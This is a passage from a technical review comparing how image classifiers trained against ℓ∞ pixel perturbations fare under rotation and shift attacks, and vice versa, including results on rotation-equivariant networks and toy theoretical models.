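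Tramèr and Boneh trained one wide ResNet against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, half the usual bound, using ten PGD steps per image. They trained another on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. They then tested each network against the other attack, measuring accuracy on 1,000 test images. The other two teams report percentages to two decimal places, which is consistent with using the full test set of 10,000.

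Rowe and colleagues used a larger wide ResNet (WRN-34-10), an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031 and a training method called TRADES, which splits the training objective in two:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(w,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}D(w,x,x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes changes in the network's output under attack, with $D$ measuring the difference between its outputs on the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. A larger β puts more weight on robustness. Rowe's team tried β = 3 and β = 6. For the ℓ∞ network with β = 6, they used one that the TRADES team had already trained and released.

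### Accuracy under the attack a network never saw

| Study | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Nothing | 92.62% | – | 2.80% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 80.21% | – | 6.02% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
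| Rowe and colleagues | Nothing | 93.68% | 0.00% | 25.94% |
| Rowe and colleagues | ℓ∞ (β = 6) | 84.92% | 53.01% | 18.51% |
| Rowe and colleagues | Rotation and shift (β = 6) | 94.91% | 0.00% | 81.98% |

A network trained against one attack does well against it but very badly against the other. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network labels 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack, but only 8.9% under rotation and shift. Their rotation-trained network labels 82.5% correctly under rotation and shift, but none under ℓ∞ perturbations, even with the smaller bound. Rowe's networks show the same pattern with a different training method and a bound about twice as large.

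The ℓ∞ figures depend on the strength of the attack. Tramèr and Boneh used PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Rowe's team used Adaptive AutoAttack, a newer white-box attack, which reduced their ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 53.01%, compared with 56.63% under PGD with 20 steps. A stronger attack might therefore lower the 71.0% by a few points, but this would be a small change relative to a gap of more than 60 points.

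The two rotation-trained networks have almost the same accuracy under rotation and shift, 82.5% and 81.98%. This is surprising because the undefended networks in the same two papers are 20 points apart, with Rowe's scoring higher.

Rotation training gives no useful protection against ℓ∞ attacks at these bounds, where the networks score zero. Because the undefended networks also score zero, it is unclear whether rotation training helps slightly or does harm. Testing this would require a bound small enough that the undefended network still classifies some images correctly. Under rotation attacks, accuracy can rise or fall from the undefended baseline, so the effect of ℓ∞ training can be examined more closely.

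### Correcting for clean accuracy

ℓ∞ training makes networks worse at labelling unaltered images. It cost Engstrom's network 12.4 points of clean accuracy, Rowe's 8.8 and Tramèr and Boneh's 3.7. (Rotation training was much cheaper, and Rowe's rotation-trained network was actually more accurate on clean images than the undefended one.) An image that a network already gets wrong counts as a failure under any attack, so some of the difference in accuracy under rotation may have nothing to do with rotation.

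A simple correction is to divide:

$$\text{share of correct answers kept}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Under the worst rotation alone, Engstrom's undefended and ℓ∞-trained networks keep practically the same share of their correct answers. The undefended network's accuracy falls from 92.62% to 24.71%, so it keeps 26.7%, and the ℓ∞-trained network's falls from 80.21% to 20.98%, so it keeps 26.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, which is more than a point on 10,000 images. The ℓ∞-trained network's lower accuracy under rotation is therefore not good evidence that ℓ∞ training made it more vulnerable to rotation.

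| Study | Permitted change | Share kept, undefended | Share kept, ℓ∞-trained | Change in uncorrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Rotation alone | 26.7% | 26.2% | −3.7 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Shift alone | 71.4% | 73.6% | −7.2 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Rotation and shift | 3.0% | 7.5% | +3.2 points |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Rotation and shift | 6.2% | 9.7% | +3.0 points |
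| Rowe and colleagues (β = 6) | Rotation and shift | 27.7% | 21.8% | −7.4 points |
| Rowe and colleagues (β = 3) | Rotation and shift | 27.7% | 17.9% | −10.4 points |

For Engstrom's grid, the division gives exactly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack, because the grid includes the unaltered image. Rowe's grid has twelve evenly spaced angles, so it skips 0°. The network could therefore misclassify an upright image but classify it correctly at all twelve angles, though this must be rare.

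A more serious weakness of the correction is that it scores the two networks on different images. Engstrom's ℓ∞-trained network classifies 80.21% of images correctly, and these are presumably the easier ones. Easy images probably survive rotation better too, which would inflate the ℓ∞-trained network's score. Suppose the undefended network were scored only on those same images. If they included every image it classifies correctly under rotation, its share would be 24.71/80.21, or 30.8%. A fair comparison is therefore probably between 26.2% for the ℓ∞-trained network and somewhere from 26.7% to 30.8% for the undefended one. ℓ∞ training either left robustness to rotation alone unchanged or reduced it by a few points.

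This problem affects the other conclusions less. Where the corrected and uncorrected figures move in the same direction, restricting the test to easier images would not reverse the result. They move in the same direction in every row for rotation and shift together.

### Are the two kinds of robustness unrelated or opposed?

Engstrom and colleagues called the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", meaning that training for one has little effect on the other. Tramèr and Boneh, however, wrote that robustness to one type of perturbation has sometimes come with greater vulnerability to another.

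Engstrom's result for rotation alone fits the "unrelated" claim well. The results for rotation and shift together are harder to fit to either claim, because ℓ∞ training helped a little in two studies and hurt in the third. Neither small gain looks like chance. In Tramèr and Boneh's sample, 89 images were still classified correctly under attack with ℓ∞ training and 59 without it, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. But each team trained only one or two networks of each kind, and retraining could shift the figures by an unknown amount.

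Rowe's study is the one that supports "opposed", and it also has the unexplained baseline. Its ℓ∞-trained network is more accurate under rotation and shift (18.51%) than the other two ℓ∞-trained networks (6.02% and 8.9%), and it looks bad only because the undefended network scored 25.94%. If that undefended network had scored 3% or 6%, as in the other papers, its ℓ∞-trained counterpart's 18.51% would have meant the largest gain of the three. The loss depends so heavily on one odd number that it is hard to give it much weight.

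Rowe's two ℓ∞-trained networks also fit poorly with the idea that robustness to one attack comes at the expense of robustness to the other. The network with β = 6 was more robust than the one with β = 3 to both ℓ∞ perturbations (53.01% against 51.20%) and rotation and shift (18.51% against 15.50%). Different teams trained the two networks, so the difference in β may not explain these results.

Rowe's paper has one more piece of evidence that the two kinds of robustness are opposed. The team measured how far the logits moved when they rotated and shifted 128 CIFAR-10 images. Under small transformations, the median movement was near zero for the undefended network and larger for the networks with ℓ∞ training. But the median describes a typical image under a typical transformation, and the same undefended network failed on three quarters of images in the worst case.

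The clearest case of opposition is on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where ℓ∞ training reduced the accuracy of Engstrom's network under the full grid from 26.02% to 1.20%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Shifts were responsible for the drop. Accuracy under the worst shift alone fell from 89.80% to 34.13%, while accuracy under the worst rotation alone rose slightly, from 70.98% to 72.03%. The result is therefore not evidence that ℓ∞ training makes a network more vulnerable to rotation, and nothing similar happened on CIFAR-10.

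### Where the small gain comes from

In Engstrom's CIFAR-10 figures, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy under the worst rotation and under the worst shift, but raised it when the attacker could use both. After the correction, the two networks are nearly equal against rotations alone and shifts alone. The gain from ℓ∞ training appears only when the two are combined, where the undefended network keeps 3.0% of its correct answers and the ℓ∞-trained network keeps 7.5%.

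One possible explanation is that ℓ∞ training makes the loss change more smoothly as the image turns and moves, so that fewer isolated combinations of angle and shift cause errors. The results of the gradient attack on the same networks are consistent with this:

| Search on Engstrom's networks | Undefended | ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.13% | 19.38% |
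| Grid search | 2.80% | 6.02% |

The gradient attack is far more effective against the ℓ∞-trained network. This may be because the network's loss surface has fewer low local maxima where a search can get stuck, but none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

The table also shows that using the gradient attack alone would be misleading. Under that attack, ℓ∞ training appears to roughly halve accuracy under rotation and shift. Under worst-of-10 it makes almost no difference, and under the grid, the most reliable of the three, it helps slightly. The gradient attack makes ℓ∞ training look harmful because it overestimates the undefended network's accuracy by 60 points and the ℓ∞-trained network's by only 27.

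### Rotations of up to 10°

This bias matters for a fourth set of results, in which Hsiung and colleagues ran their gradient-based rotation attack against four ℓ∞-trained networks and the two undefended ones. The last column below is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turned into errors, so it already accounts for clean accuracy.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack (AutoAttack) | Under rotation | Correct answers lost to rotation |
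|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Undefended | 95.2% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training as in Mądry and colleagues | 87.0% | 49.2% | 79.5% | 9.3% |
| Wide ResNet | Undefended | 94.0% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 7.6% |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Wide ResNet | AWP, which also perturbs the weights during training | 85.4% | 56.2% | 77.0% | 10.5% |
| Wide ResNet | FAT, which trains on milder adversarial images | 88.1% | 51.5% | 77.0% | 13.3% |

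All four ℓ∞-trained networks lose a larger share of their correct answers than the undefended network of the same design, by 1.3 to 5.7 points. If we take these differences at face value, ℓ∞ training makes networks slightly more vulnerable to modest rotations.

But a gradient search that works better on ℓ∞-trained networks would produce the same pattern even if the true worst cases were equal. This bias is probably smaller here than in Engstrom's experiment, because a single angle within a narrow range is much easier to search than three numbers. But the differences are also small, so the bias may still explain them. The losses to rotation also don't follow ℓ∞ robustness among the three ℓ∞-trained wide ResNets. AWP is the most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations and FAT the least, yet FAT loses the most to rotation, followed by AWP and then TRADES. If gaining ℓ∞ robustness directly reduced robustness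 to rotation, AWP should have lost the most.

### Do the same images survive both attacks?

Robustness to rotations and robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations can be unrelated across networks but still correlated across images. For example, a plain picture of a ship on open water might withstand almost any attack, while a cluttered picture might fail under every attack. The results for an attacker who may choose either attack for each image provide a check, because the network still classifies an image correctly only if the image withstands both attacks.

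Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network resists the ℓ∞ attack on nearly all of the few images where it resists rotation and shift. Of the 1,000 test images, it still classifies 89 correctly under rotation and shift, and it also classifies 87 of those correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. If resistance to the two attacks were independent among the images the network labels correctly without an attack, we would expect about 69 rather than 87.

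Rowe's ℓ∞-trained network with β = 6 shows no such overlap. It correctly classifies 18.51% of images under rotation and shift and 10.55% when the attacker may choose either attack, so about 57% of the images that survive rotation and shift also survive the ℓ∞ attack. Among all images it labels correctly without an attack, 62% survive the ℓ∞ attack. With β = 3, the rates are 61% for images that survive rotation and shift and 59% for all correctly labeled images. In these networks, images that survive rotation and shift are about as likely to survive ℓ∞ perturbations as correctly labeled images in general.

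The smaller ℓ∞ bound may explain part of the disagreement. At 4/255, most images are still classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, and the 9% that are also classified correctly under rotation in Tramèr and Boneh's test may be the easiest in the set. Rowe's search leaves twice as many correctly classified, and these probably include some harder images.

### Newer ℓ∞-robust networks

ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved a good deal since most of these networks were trained, but tests on rotation have not kept up. *CARBEN* (2022), a leaderboard for attacks that combine several changes, includes a much larger wide ResNet (WRN-70-16) whose training used 100 million synthetic images. It has a clean accuracy of 88.74% and 66.10% under ℓ∞ attack, well above the TRADES networks. Under a combination of changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, its accuracy is 17.37%. In Hsiung's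 tests with the same five changes, a TRADES network had 8.1% and an undefended wide ResNet 29.9%.

The newer network is thus better than TRADES against this combination but worse than the undefended network. Rotation is unlikely to be the main reason. When Hsiung's team applied each change separately, the TRADES network lost 18.2% of its correct answers to brightness changes, and the undefended network lost 5.3%. The losses were 16.9% and 2.9% for contrast changes, and 9.5% and 7.6% for rotation. The combined attack therefore probably measures mainly how ℓ∞-trained networks respond to changes in light and colour.

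More recent work tests networks against a wider range of attacks, which does not necessarily include rotation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) takes CIFAR-10 networks trained on one attack and tests them against twelve, including ℓ∞ perturbations, artificial snow and JPEG compression. Two of the twelve move pixels, but neither rotates the whole image. The attack by Xiao and colleagues gives each pixel its own displacement, and the other applies an elastic distortion. No one appears to have published a grid search over rotations for the strongest ℓ∞-robust networks of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether they resist rotation better than earlier ones.

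## Experiments that change the training or architecture to handle rotation

Engstrom and colleagues raised the worst-case accuracy of their small ResNet under rotations and shifts from 2.80% to 77.33% by changing how they trained and used the network, without changing its design. Other researchers have built networks whose layers respond predictably to a rotated image. Several experiments have measured whether either kind of change also affects ℓ∞ robustness.

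### Augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

The simplest remedy is data augmentation. Training with random rotations of up to 30° and random shifts of up to 3 pixels takes very little extra computation, and it raised accuracy under the 775-point grid search from 2.80% to 58.90%.

The same network scored 90.92% on random transformations, slightly above its clean accuracy of 90.02%, but its worst-case accuracy was 32 points below its score on random transformations. Testing only on random rotations would miss this weakness. Augmentation reduces the average loss, so an image can still have a few angles that fool the network after training.

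Worst-of-10 training targets those angles by running the worst-of-10 attack on each training image and training on the result. This raised accuracy under the grid search to 69.17% and reduced clean accuracy less than augmentation did.

Worst-of-10 training is roughly six times slower than normal training, according to Engstrom and colleagues, because each step needs ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass, instead of one of each. Training on the worst point of the full grid would need 775 forward passes per image, making it nearly 400 times slower than normal training if forward and backward passes take equally long. Gradient steps would need less computation, but they are poor at finding the worst rotation.

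Voting is used at test time and needs no retraining. The program classifies several randomly transformed copies of the input image and returns the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues limited the random rotations to 15° and the shifts to 5% of the image's width, or 1.6 pixels. Suppose an attacker finds an image that the network misclassifies when it is rotated by 20°, but classifies correctly at most angles between 5° and 35°. Most of the copies will then get the right label, so the vote will return it. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of copies.

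| Training | Clean | Random rotation and shift | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst of both | Worst of both, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without random crops | 90.34% | 54.64% | 46.07% | 18.34% | 1.86% | – |
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% | 7.85% |
| Augmentation, ±30° | 90.02% | 90.92% | 79.01% | 76.33% | 58.90% | 69.65% |
| Augmentation, ±40° | 88.83% | 91.18% | 77.42% | 76.80% | 61.69% | 76.54% |
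| Worst-of-10, ±30° | 91.34% | 92.35% | 83.01% | 81.82% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| Worst-of-10, ±40° | 91.00% | 92.11% | 82.15% | 82.25% | 71.15% | 81.52% |

Standard training already includes some spatial augmentation, because random crops act as small shifts. Without these crops, accuracy under the worst shift falls by 20 points (first two rows).

Voting does little for the standard network and lowers its clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%, because it tilts upright images that the network would have handled well. For the networks trained on rotations, voting raises clean accuracy too, for example from 91.34% to 93.38% after worst-of-10 training. Augmentation with voting (69.65%) does about as well as worst-of-10 training without it (69.17%), so a developer can choose whether to do the extra computation during training or when the network is used.

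Training on rotations up to ±40° and shifts up to ±4 pixels, a wider range than the attacker may use, raises accuracy by two or three points without voting and by four to seven with it. If the attacker rotates an image by 30° and the vote rotates it by another 15°, the network receives it at 45°, well outside a ±30° training range.

Some of these gains depend on the setting. The earlier comparison of fills showed that an augmented network loses almost 20 points when the attacker fills the corners with mirrored pixels instead of black. Cropping matters less, as augmentation reached 63.64% with a black surround that keeps the whole picture in view. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, augmentation raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.42% to 32.90% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-10 training reached a worst-case accuracy of 52.76%.

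Network size probably also matters. The rotation-trained wide ResNets of Tramèr and Boneh and of Rowe and colleagues reached about 82% without voting.

### Changing one kind of robustness in steps

If the two kinds of robustness conflict, gradually strengthening one should gradually weaken the other. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) tested for this trade-off in both directions. They trained some networks on random rotations with maximum angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 180°, and measured their ℓ∞ robustness. They trained others against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and measured their robustness to rotation. The networks included ResNets and VGG16, an older 16-layer convolutional network.

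They found the pattern in both series, on CIFAR-10 and on other datasets. Networks trained on wider rotations were easier to fool with pixel changes, and networks trained with larger ε were less stable under rotation. (They also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical model.)

These tests rotate pictures by random angles drawn from a range of up to ±180° and report the average score. Only a sixth of the ±180° range lies within the usual ±30°, and many of the test pictures are close to upside down. The experiments therefore measure ordinary tolerance of rotation, not what an attacker who picks the angle could do.

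### Rate of invariance and accuracy

Kamath and colleagues mostly plot the rate of invariance instead of accuracy. With $r$ for a random rotation, it is

$$\text{rate of invariance}=\Pr\big(f(r(X))=f(X)\big)$$

The rate of invariance is the share of images that keep the same label after rotation, whether or not the label is right. A classifier that labels every image "frog" has a rate of invariance of 100% and an accuracy of 10%. The matching measure for ℓ∞ attacks is the share of images that keep the same label under attack.

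The two measures are related. An image that keeps its label is either right both times or wrong both times, so only images that change labels can make the two accuracies differ:

$$\big|\text{accuracy on rotated images}-\text{clean accuracy}\big|\le 1-\text{rate of invariance}$$

Plotting invariance makes networks with different clean accuracies easier to compare, because every curve starts at 100%. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* calls the measures reasonable proxies for accuracy when clean accuracy is high, and shows similar trends for both. But some of the networks that matter most here have low clean accuracy.

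In the second series, the effect of ℓ∞ training on robustness to rotation depends on the measure. The rate of invariance falls as ε grows, but accuracy on random rotations of up to ±180° falls little or not at all. VGG16's accuracy on these rotations was 33.99% without adversarial training and 33.07% after PGD training at 8/255, a difference within the variation between runs, even though clean accuracy fell by almost 13 points. With ResNet18, or with TRADES in place of PGD, the drop in random-rotation accuracy was around two points. The measures can diverge because a rotation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which counts towards accuracy but against invariance.

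### What full rotations cost a PGD-trained network

Training with rotations seems to reduce ℓ∞ robustness more than ℓ∞ adversarial training reduces robustness to rotations. *Can we have it all?* gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks trained with and without random rotations of up to ±180°, using PGD with ε = 8/255 as the ℓ∞ attack.

| Network | Adversarial training | Rotations in training | Clean | Under ℓ∞ attack | Random rotation | ℓ∞ accuracy as a share of clean |
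|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | None | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% | 0% |
| VGG16 | None | ±180° | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% | 0% |
| VGG16 | PGD | None | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% | 56% |
| VGG16 | PGD | ±180° | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% | 60% |
| VGG16 | TRADES | None | 79.35% | 46.90% | 32.20% | 59% |
| VGG16 | TRADES | ±180° | 62.38% | 29.93% | 61.85% | 48% |
| ResNet18 | PGD | None | 83.72% | 47.67% | 33.50% | 57% |
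| ResNet18 | PGD | ±180° | 65.30% | 38.00% | 64.53% | 58% |
| ResNet18 | TRADES | None | 81.83% | 50.92% | 32.96% | 62% |
| ResNet18 | TRADES | ±180° | 68.15% | 36.13% | 68.22% | 53% |

Adding full rotations to VGG16's PGD training raised random-rotation accuracy from 33.07% to 53.69% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 44.88% to 32.79%. The drop in ℓ∞ accuracy does not depend much on attack strength. With 100 PGD steps in the attack instead of 10, accuracy was 43.27% without rotation training and 32.71% with it, so the gap narrows only from about 12 points to between 10 and 11.

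The network got worse at labelling images in general. Clean accuracy fell from 80.08% to 54.60%, which is twice the loss in ℓ∞ accuracy. As a share of clean accuracy, ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, so the result is not a straight exchange of one kind of robustness for the other.

That rise is weak evidence against a trade-off. As in the earlier comparison of ℓ∞-trained and undefended networks, the less accurate network's share is probably measured on easier images. On those images the other network's share could be as high as 44.88/54.60, or 82%, so the fair comparison is between 60% and a figure somewhere from 56% to 82%.

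The TRADES results are more informative. With TRADES, the share fell from 59% to 48% for VGG16 and from 62% to 53% for ResNet18. Correcting for easier images would make those falls larger, so TRADES networks do seem to lose ℓ∞ robustness beyond their general loss of accuracy. It is unclear why PGD training behaves differently. TRADES has a separate term for the loss on images without an ℓ∞ perturbation, and it kept more clean accuracy when rotations were added, so the two methods may balance the same goals differently.

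The trade-off also appears in networks trained without adversarial examples, provided the attack is weak enough to leave them some accuracy. At 8/255, these networks had almost no ℓ∞ robustness to lose. At 2/255, the VGG16 trained on all rotations changed its label on more than half the images, and networks trained on narrower ranges were more robust. The clearest drop is on handwritten digits, where accuracy under PGD fell from about 65% to 20% as the training range widened from 0° to ±180°. The average ℓ2 distance from a test image to the nearest change of label also fell, from about 5 to below 4.

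None of this shows that the conflict is unavoidable. Recognizing a truck at every angle is harder than recognizing it upright, and it cost VGG16 almost 8 points of clean accuracy even without adversarial training. A network that must also resist pixel changes might just run out of capacity or training data. ResNet18, the more accurate of the two designs, paid less than VGG16 for the combination under PGD training, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Training on ±30° would probably cost less than training on the full circle. In Engstrom's experiments it took only one to three points off clean accuracy. (Kamath and colleagues also propose a gradual training schedule to reduce the cost.)

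### Networks that turn with the image

Instead of showing a network many rotated pictures, one can build the symmetry into its layers. An ordinary convolutional layer slides the same small filter over every position, so if the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. A rotation-equivariant layer extends this idea to turns. For a rotation $g$, an equivariant function satisfies

$$f(g\cdot x)=\rho(g)\,f(x)$$

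where $\rho(g)$ is the matching change in the output. In the most common design, the layer applies each filter in four orientations: 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Turning the image by 90° turns each of the four resulting maps and makes them swap places. If the last layers average over positions and orientations, the final label is the same for all four versions of the image. The network is then invariant to quarter turns.

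A quarter turn moves every pixel centre exactly onto another, so it needs no interpolation. But the usual attack only allows rotations of up to 30°, so the network's built-in symmetry under quarter turns gives no guarantee against the rotations an attacker would use. Any resistance at 10° or 20° has to come from what the network learns, perhaps with some help from the shared filters.

Exact invariance doesn't guarantee ℓ∞ robustness either. Kamath and colleagues point out that the rotations involved only rearrange pixel values, so rotating a perturbation doesn't change its ℓ∞ size. If a perturbation fools an invariant network on an upright image, the rotated perturbation fools it on the rotated image, so the network is equally easy to fool in either orientation. This doesn't establish whether the network is easy or hard to fool overall, and experiments have given conflicting answers.

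### How hard each study tried to fool its networks

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) mainly tests equivariant networks on rotations and shifts. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) examines whether tolerance of shifts makes networks easier to fool with pixel changes. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotation-equivariant layers give ℓ∞ robustness without adversarial training. The three studies used attacks of different strengths.

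| Study | ℓ∞ attack | Test of rotation or shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dumont and colleagues | Fast gradient sign method, bound not stated | Average over rotations up to ±10° and shifts up to ±3 pixels |
| Singla and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps of ε/5, one random start | Random circular shifts |
| Kamath and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255, with longer runs as a check | Random rotations up to ±180°, and random shifts |
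| Wang and colleagues | Fast gradient sign method and PGD, number and size of steps not stated | None |

None of the four studies used AutoAttack or searched for the worst rotation of each image on an equivariant network. Ten PGD steps are usually enough to break an undefended network, so a low score in these studies is believable, but a high score needs more evidence.

### Equivariant layers against rotations

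Dumont and colleagues compared a 44-layer ResNet with an equivariant version with the same number of parameters (2.6 million). To each image the network had labelled correctly, they applied rotations of up to 10° in either direction, in 1° steps, along with the shifts. Their success rate is the average share of these transformations that caused a misclassification, so one misclassification doesn't make the whole image count as a failure, as it would in a grid search.

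| Transformation | Fooled the ordinary ResNet | Fooled the equivariant ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| Shift | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Separate displacement of each pixel | 83.4% | 83.1% |

The equivariant network did about 26 points better on rotations and 22 points better on shifts. Both networks have the same built-in treatment of shifts, so some of the equivariant network's advantage may come from better training in general (its clean error was 6.1%, against 8.9%) and not from the rotation symmetry.

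The ordinary ResNet's figures have a bigger problem. On average, a rotation of at most 10° fooled it 78% of the time, whereas Engstrom's undefended ResNet correctly labelled 75% of images after random rotations of up to 30°. For shifts of up to 3 pixels, the ordinary ResNet failed on 89% of images, while Engstrom's was right on 89%. Oddly, the size of the angle hardly mattered (its correlation with the attack's success was 0.07), and birds were the only class on which the attack mostly failed. A network that called almost every transformed image a bird would produce the same pattern and be wrong about nine times in ten. A fault in preparing the transformed images could cause that. This is a guess, but the CIFAR-10 comparison is too strange to rely on heavily.

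The results on other datasets are less dramatic. On handwritten digits, rotations fooled the ordinary network 1.2% of the time and the four-orientation network 0.9%. A third design, equivariant to rotations by any angle, did worse than both, at 4.8%. On ImageNet, a network with rotating filters lowered the rate from 6.5% to 5.4%. Equivariance may help against small rotations, but not reliably, and none of these studies measured the worst case.

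### Equivariant layers against pixel changes

Dumont and colleagues also ran two pixel attacks, which fooled nearly all their networks, equivariant or not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them, DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed limit on its size, and so nearly always succeeds. A fairer comparison would have measured how large the perturbations had to be.

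Kamath and colleagues also trained equivariant versions of VGG16 and ResNet18 on increasingly wide ranges of rotations. As with ordinary networks, ℓ∞ robustness fell as the range grew.

Singla and colleagues argued that built-in symmetry can itself be harmful. They studied circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Their best-controlled experiment used handwritten digits and a network with one layer of filters, each as large as the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network has no built-in tolerance of shifts. Padding the image with a wrapped-around copy of itself lets each filter slide, so it is also applied to shifted versions of the image. Going from no padding to full padding raised the share of predicted labels that stayed the same after a random shift from 18% to 98%. The networks with more padding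 were less robust to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. The networks were otherwise identical, so shift invariance is the likely cause.

The evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker. Singla and colleagues compared five ResNets, whose predictions stayed the same under more than 75% of shifts, with AlexNet (35%) and a network without convolutions (29%). The last two had lower clean accuracy but lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grew. Shift invariance may not be the cause, because the networks also differ in depth, clean accuracy and other ways that could explain the result. Vision transformers on ImageNet showed a similar pattern, but that comparison has the same problem. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results concern how quickly undefended networks fail.

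Their artificial data suggest when the harm occurs. They trained an ordinary fully connected network and a shift-invariant one to separate two classes of signals, each 2,000 numbers long, and measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. With 50 random signals per class, the distance was 0.113 for the fully connected network and only 0.033 for the shift-invariant one. With sine and cosine waves the order reversed, to 0.129 and 0.272. Shifting a random signal produces many new directions that the classifier must treat alike, whereas a shifted wave is just a mixture of the sine and cosine that were already there. Shift invariance therefore doesn't always reduce robustness. It depends on the data, and where photographs fall between these two extremes is an open question. (They also prove that invariance can shrink the gap between classes for linear classifiers.)

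### Claimed gains without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Their ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter turns, kept 52.37% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.03, compared with 54.0% for an ordinary network with PGD adversarial training. The TRADES networks discussed earlier did about as well, though under stronger attacks. If the result holds, changing the architecture improves robustness almost as much as adversarial training does, without requiring adversarial examples during training.

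There is good reason to doubt it, because the number and size of the PGD steps are unknown, so a reader can't tell whether the attack could reach the edge of the ball. The multi-step attack lowered accuracy further than the single-step attack, which left it at 67.09%. One warning sign of masked gradients is therefore absent, but that is only weak evidence that the gradients aren't masked.

The theory behind the network doesn't predict such a large gain either. One of its main theorems is that the gradient has the same length at an image and at its quarter turns. So the network is equally sensitive in all four orientations, but not necessarily less sensitive than an ordinary network.

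The results for their other designs are mixed. Two ten-layer versions that arrange or combine the equivariant layers differently fell below 15% under the single-step attack at larger bounds, and close to zero under PGD. Wang and colleagues also attacked images that already had natural defects such as blur, fog or noise:

| Design | Average accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Average accuracy, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
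| Ordinary network | 7.28% | 0.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation-equivariant layers side by side | 13.59% | 0.81% |
| The same, plus scale-equivariant layers | 2.95% | 0.00% |
| The same three kinds, with learned weights | 3.01% | 0.00% |
| Layers in sequence | 2.76% | 0.00% |

On mildly damaged images, three of the four equivariant designs did worse than the ordinary network. One of the three, which has rotation- and scale-equivariant layers side by side, had been the most robust of all five designs on undamaged images. If equivariance itself made networks robust, mild damage should not reverse the ranking.

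*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026), a study of classifiers that run on quantum circuits, also suggests that symmetry alone is not enough for robustness, since its equivariant model became more robust once the researchers removed one fragile feature. Running AutoAttack on the ten-layer network would be an easy check, since Wang and colleagues have published their code. A grid search over angles would be just as useful, because they never tested whether their rotation-equivariant networks withstand rotation.

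## Mathematical results on conflict between the two

Only a proof could show that no training method will produce a network that withstands both attacks, however many networks fail against one of them. Several papers prove that no classifier, or no classifier of a certain kind, can do well against both, but only for artificial data that are much simpler than photographs. The theorems' implications for CIFAR-10 depend on how closely its images resemble those data.

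### One strong feature and many weak ones

Most of the theorems build on a toy distribution that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced to study a different conflict, between ℓ∞ robustness and clean accuracy. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers, or features, that play the part of pixels:

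$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu y,\,1)$$

The feature $x_0$ is strong, and if $p$ is 0.95, its sign alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is weak and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the correct label.

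With 10,000 weak features and μ = 0.03, each feature's sign is right about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the wrong sign only if it falls at least three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that averages them is therefore right 99.9% of the time and beats one that uses only the strong feature.

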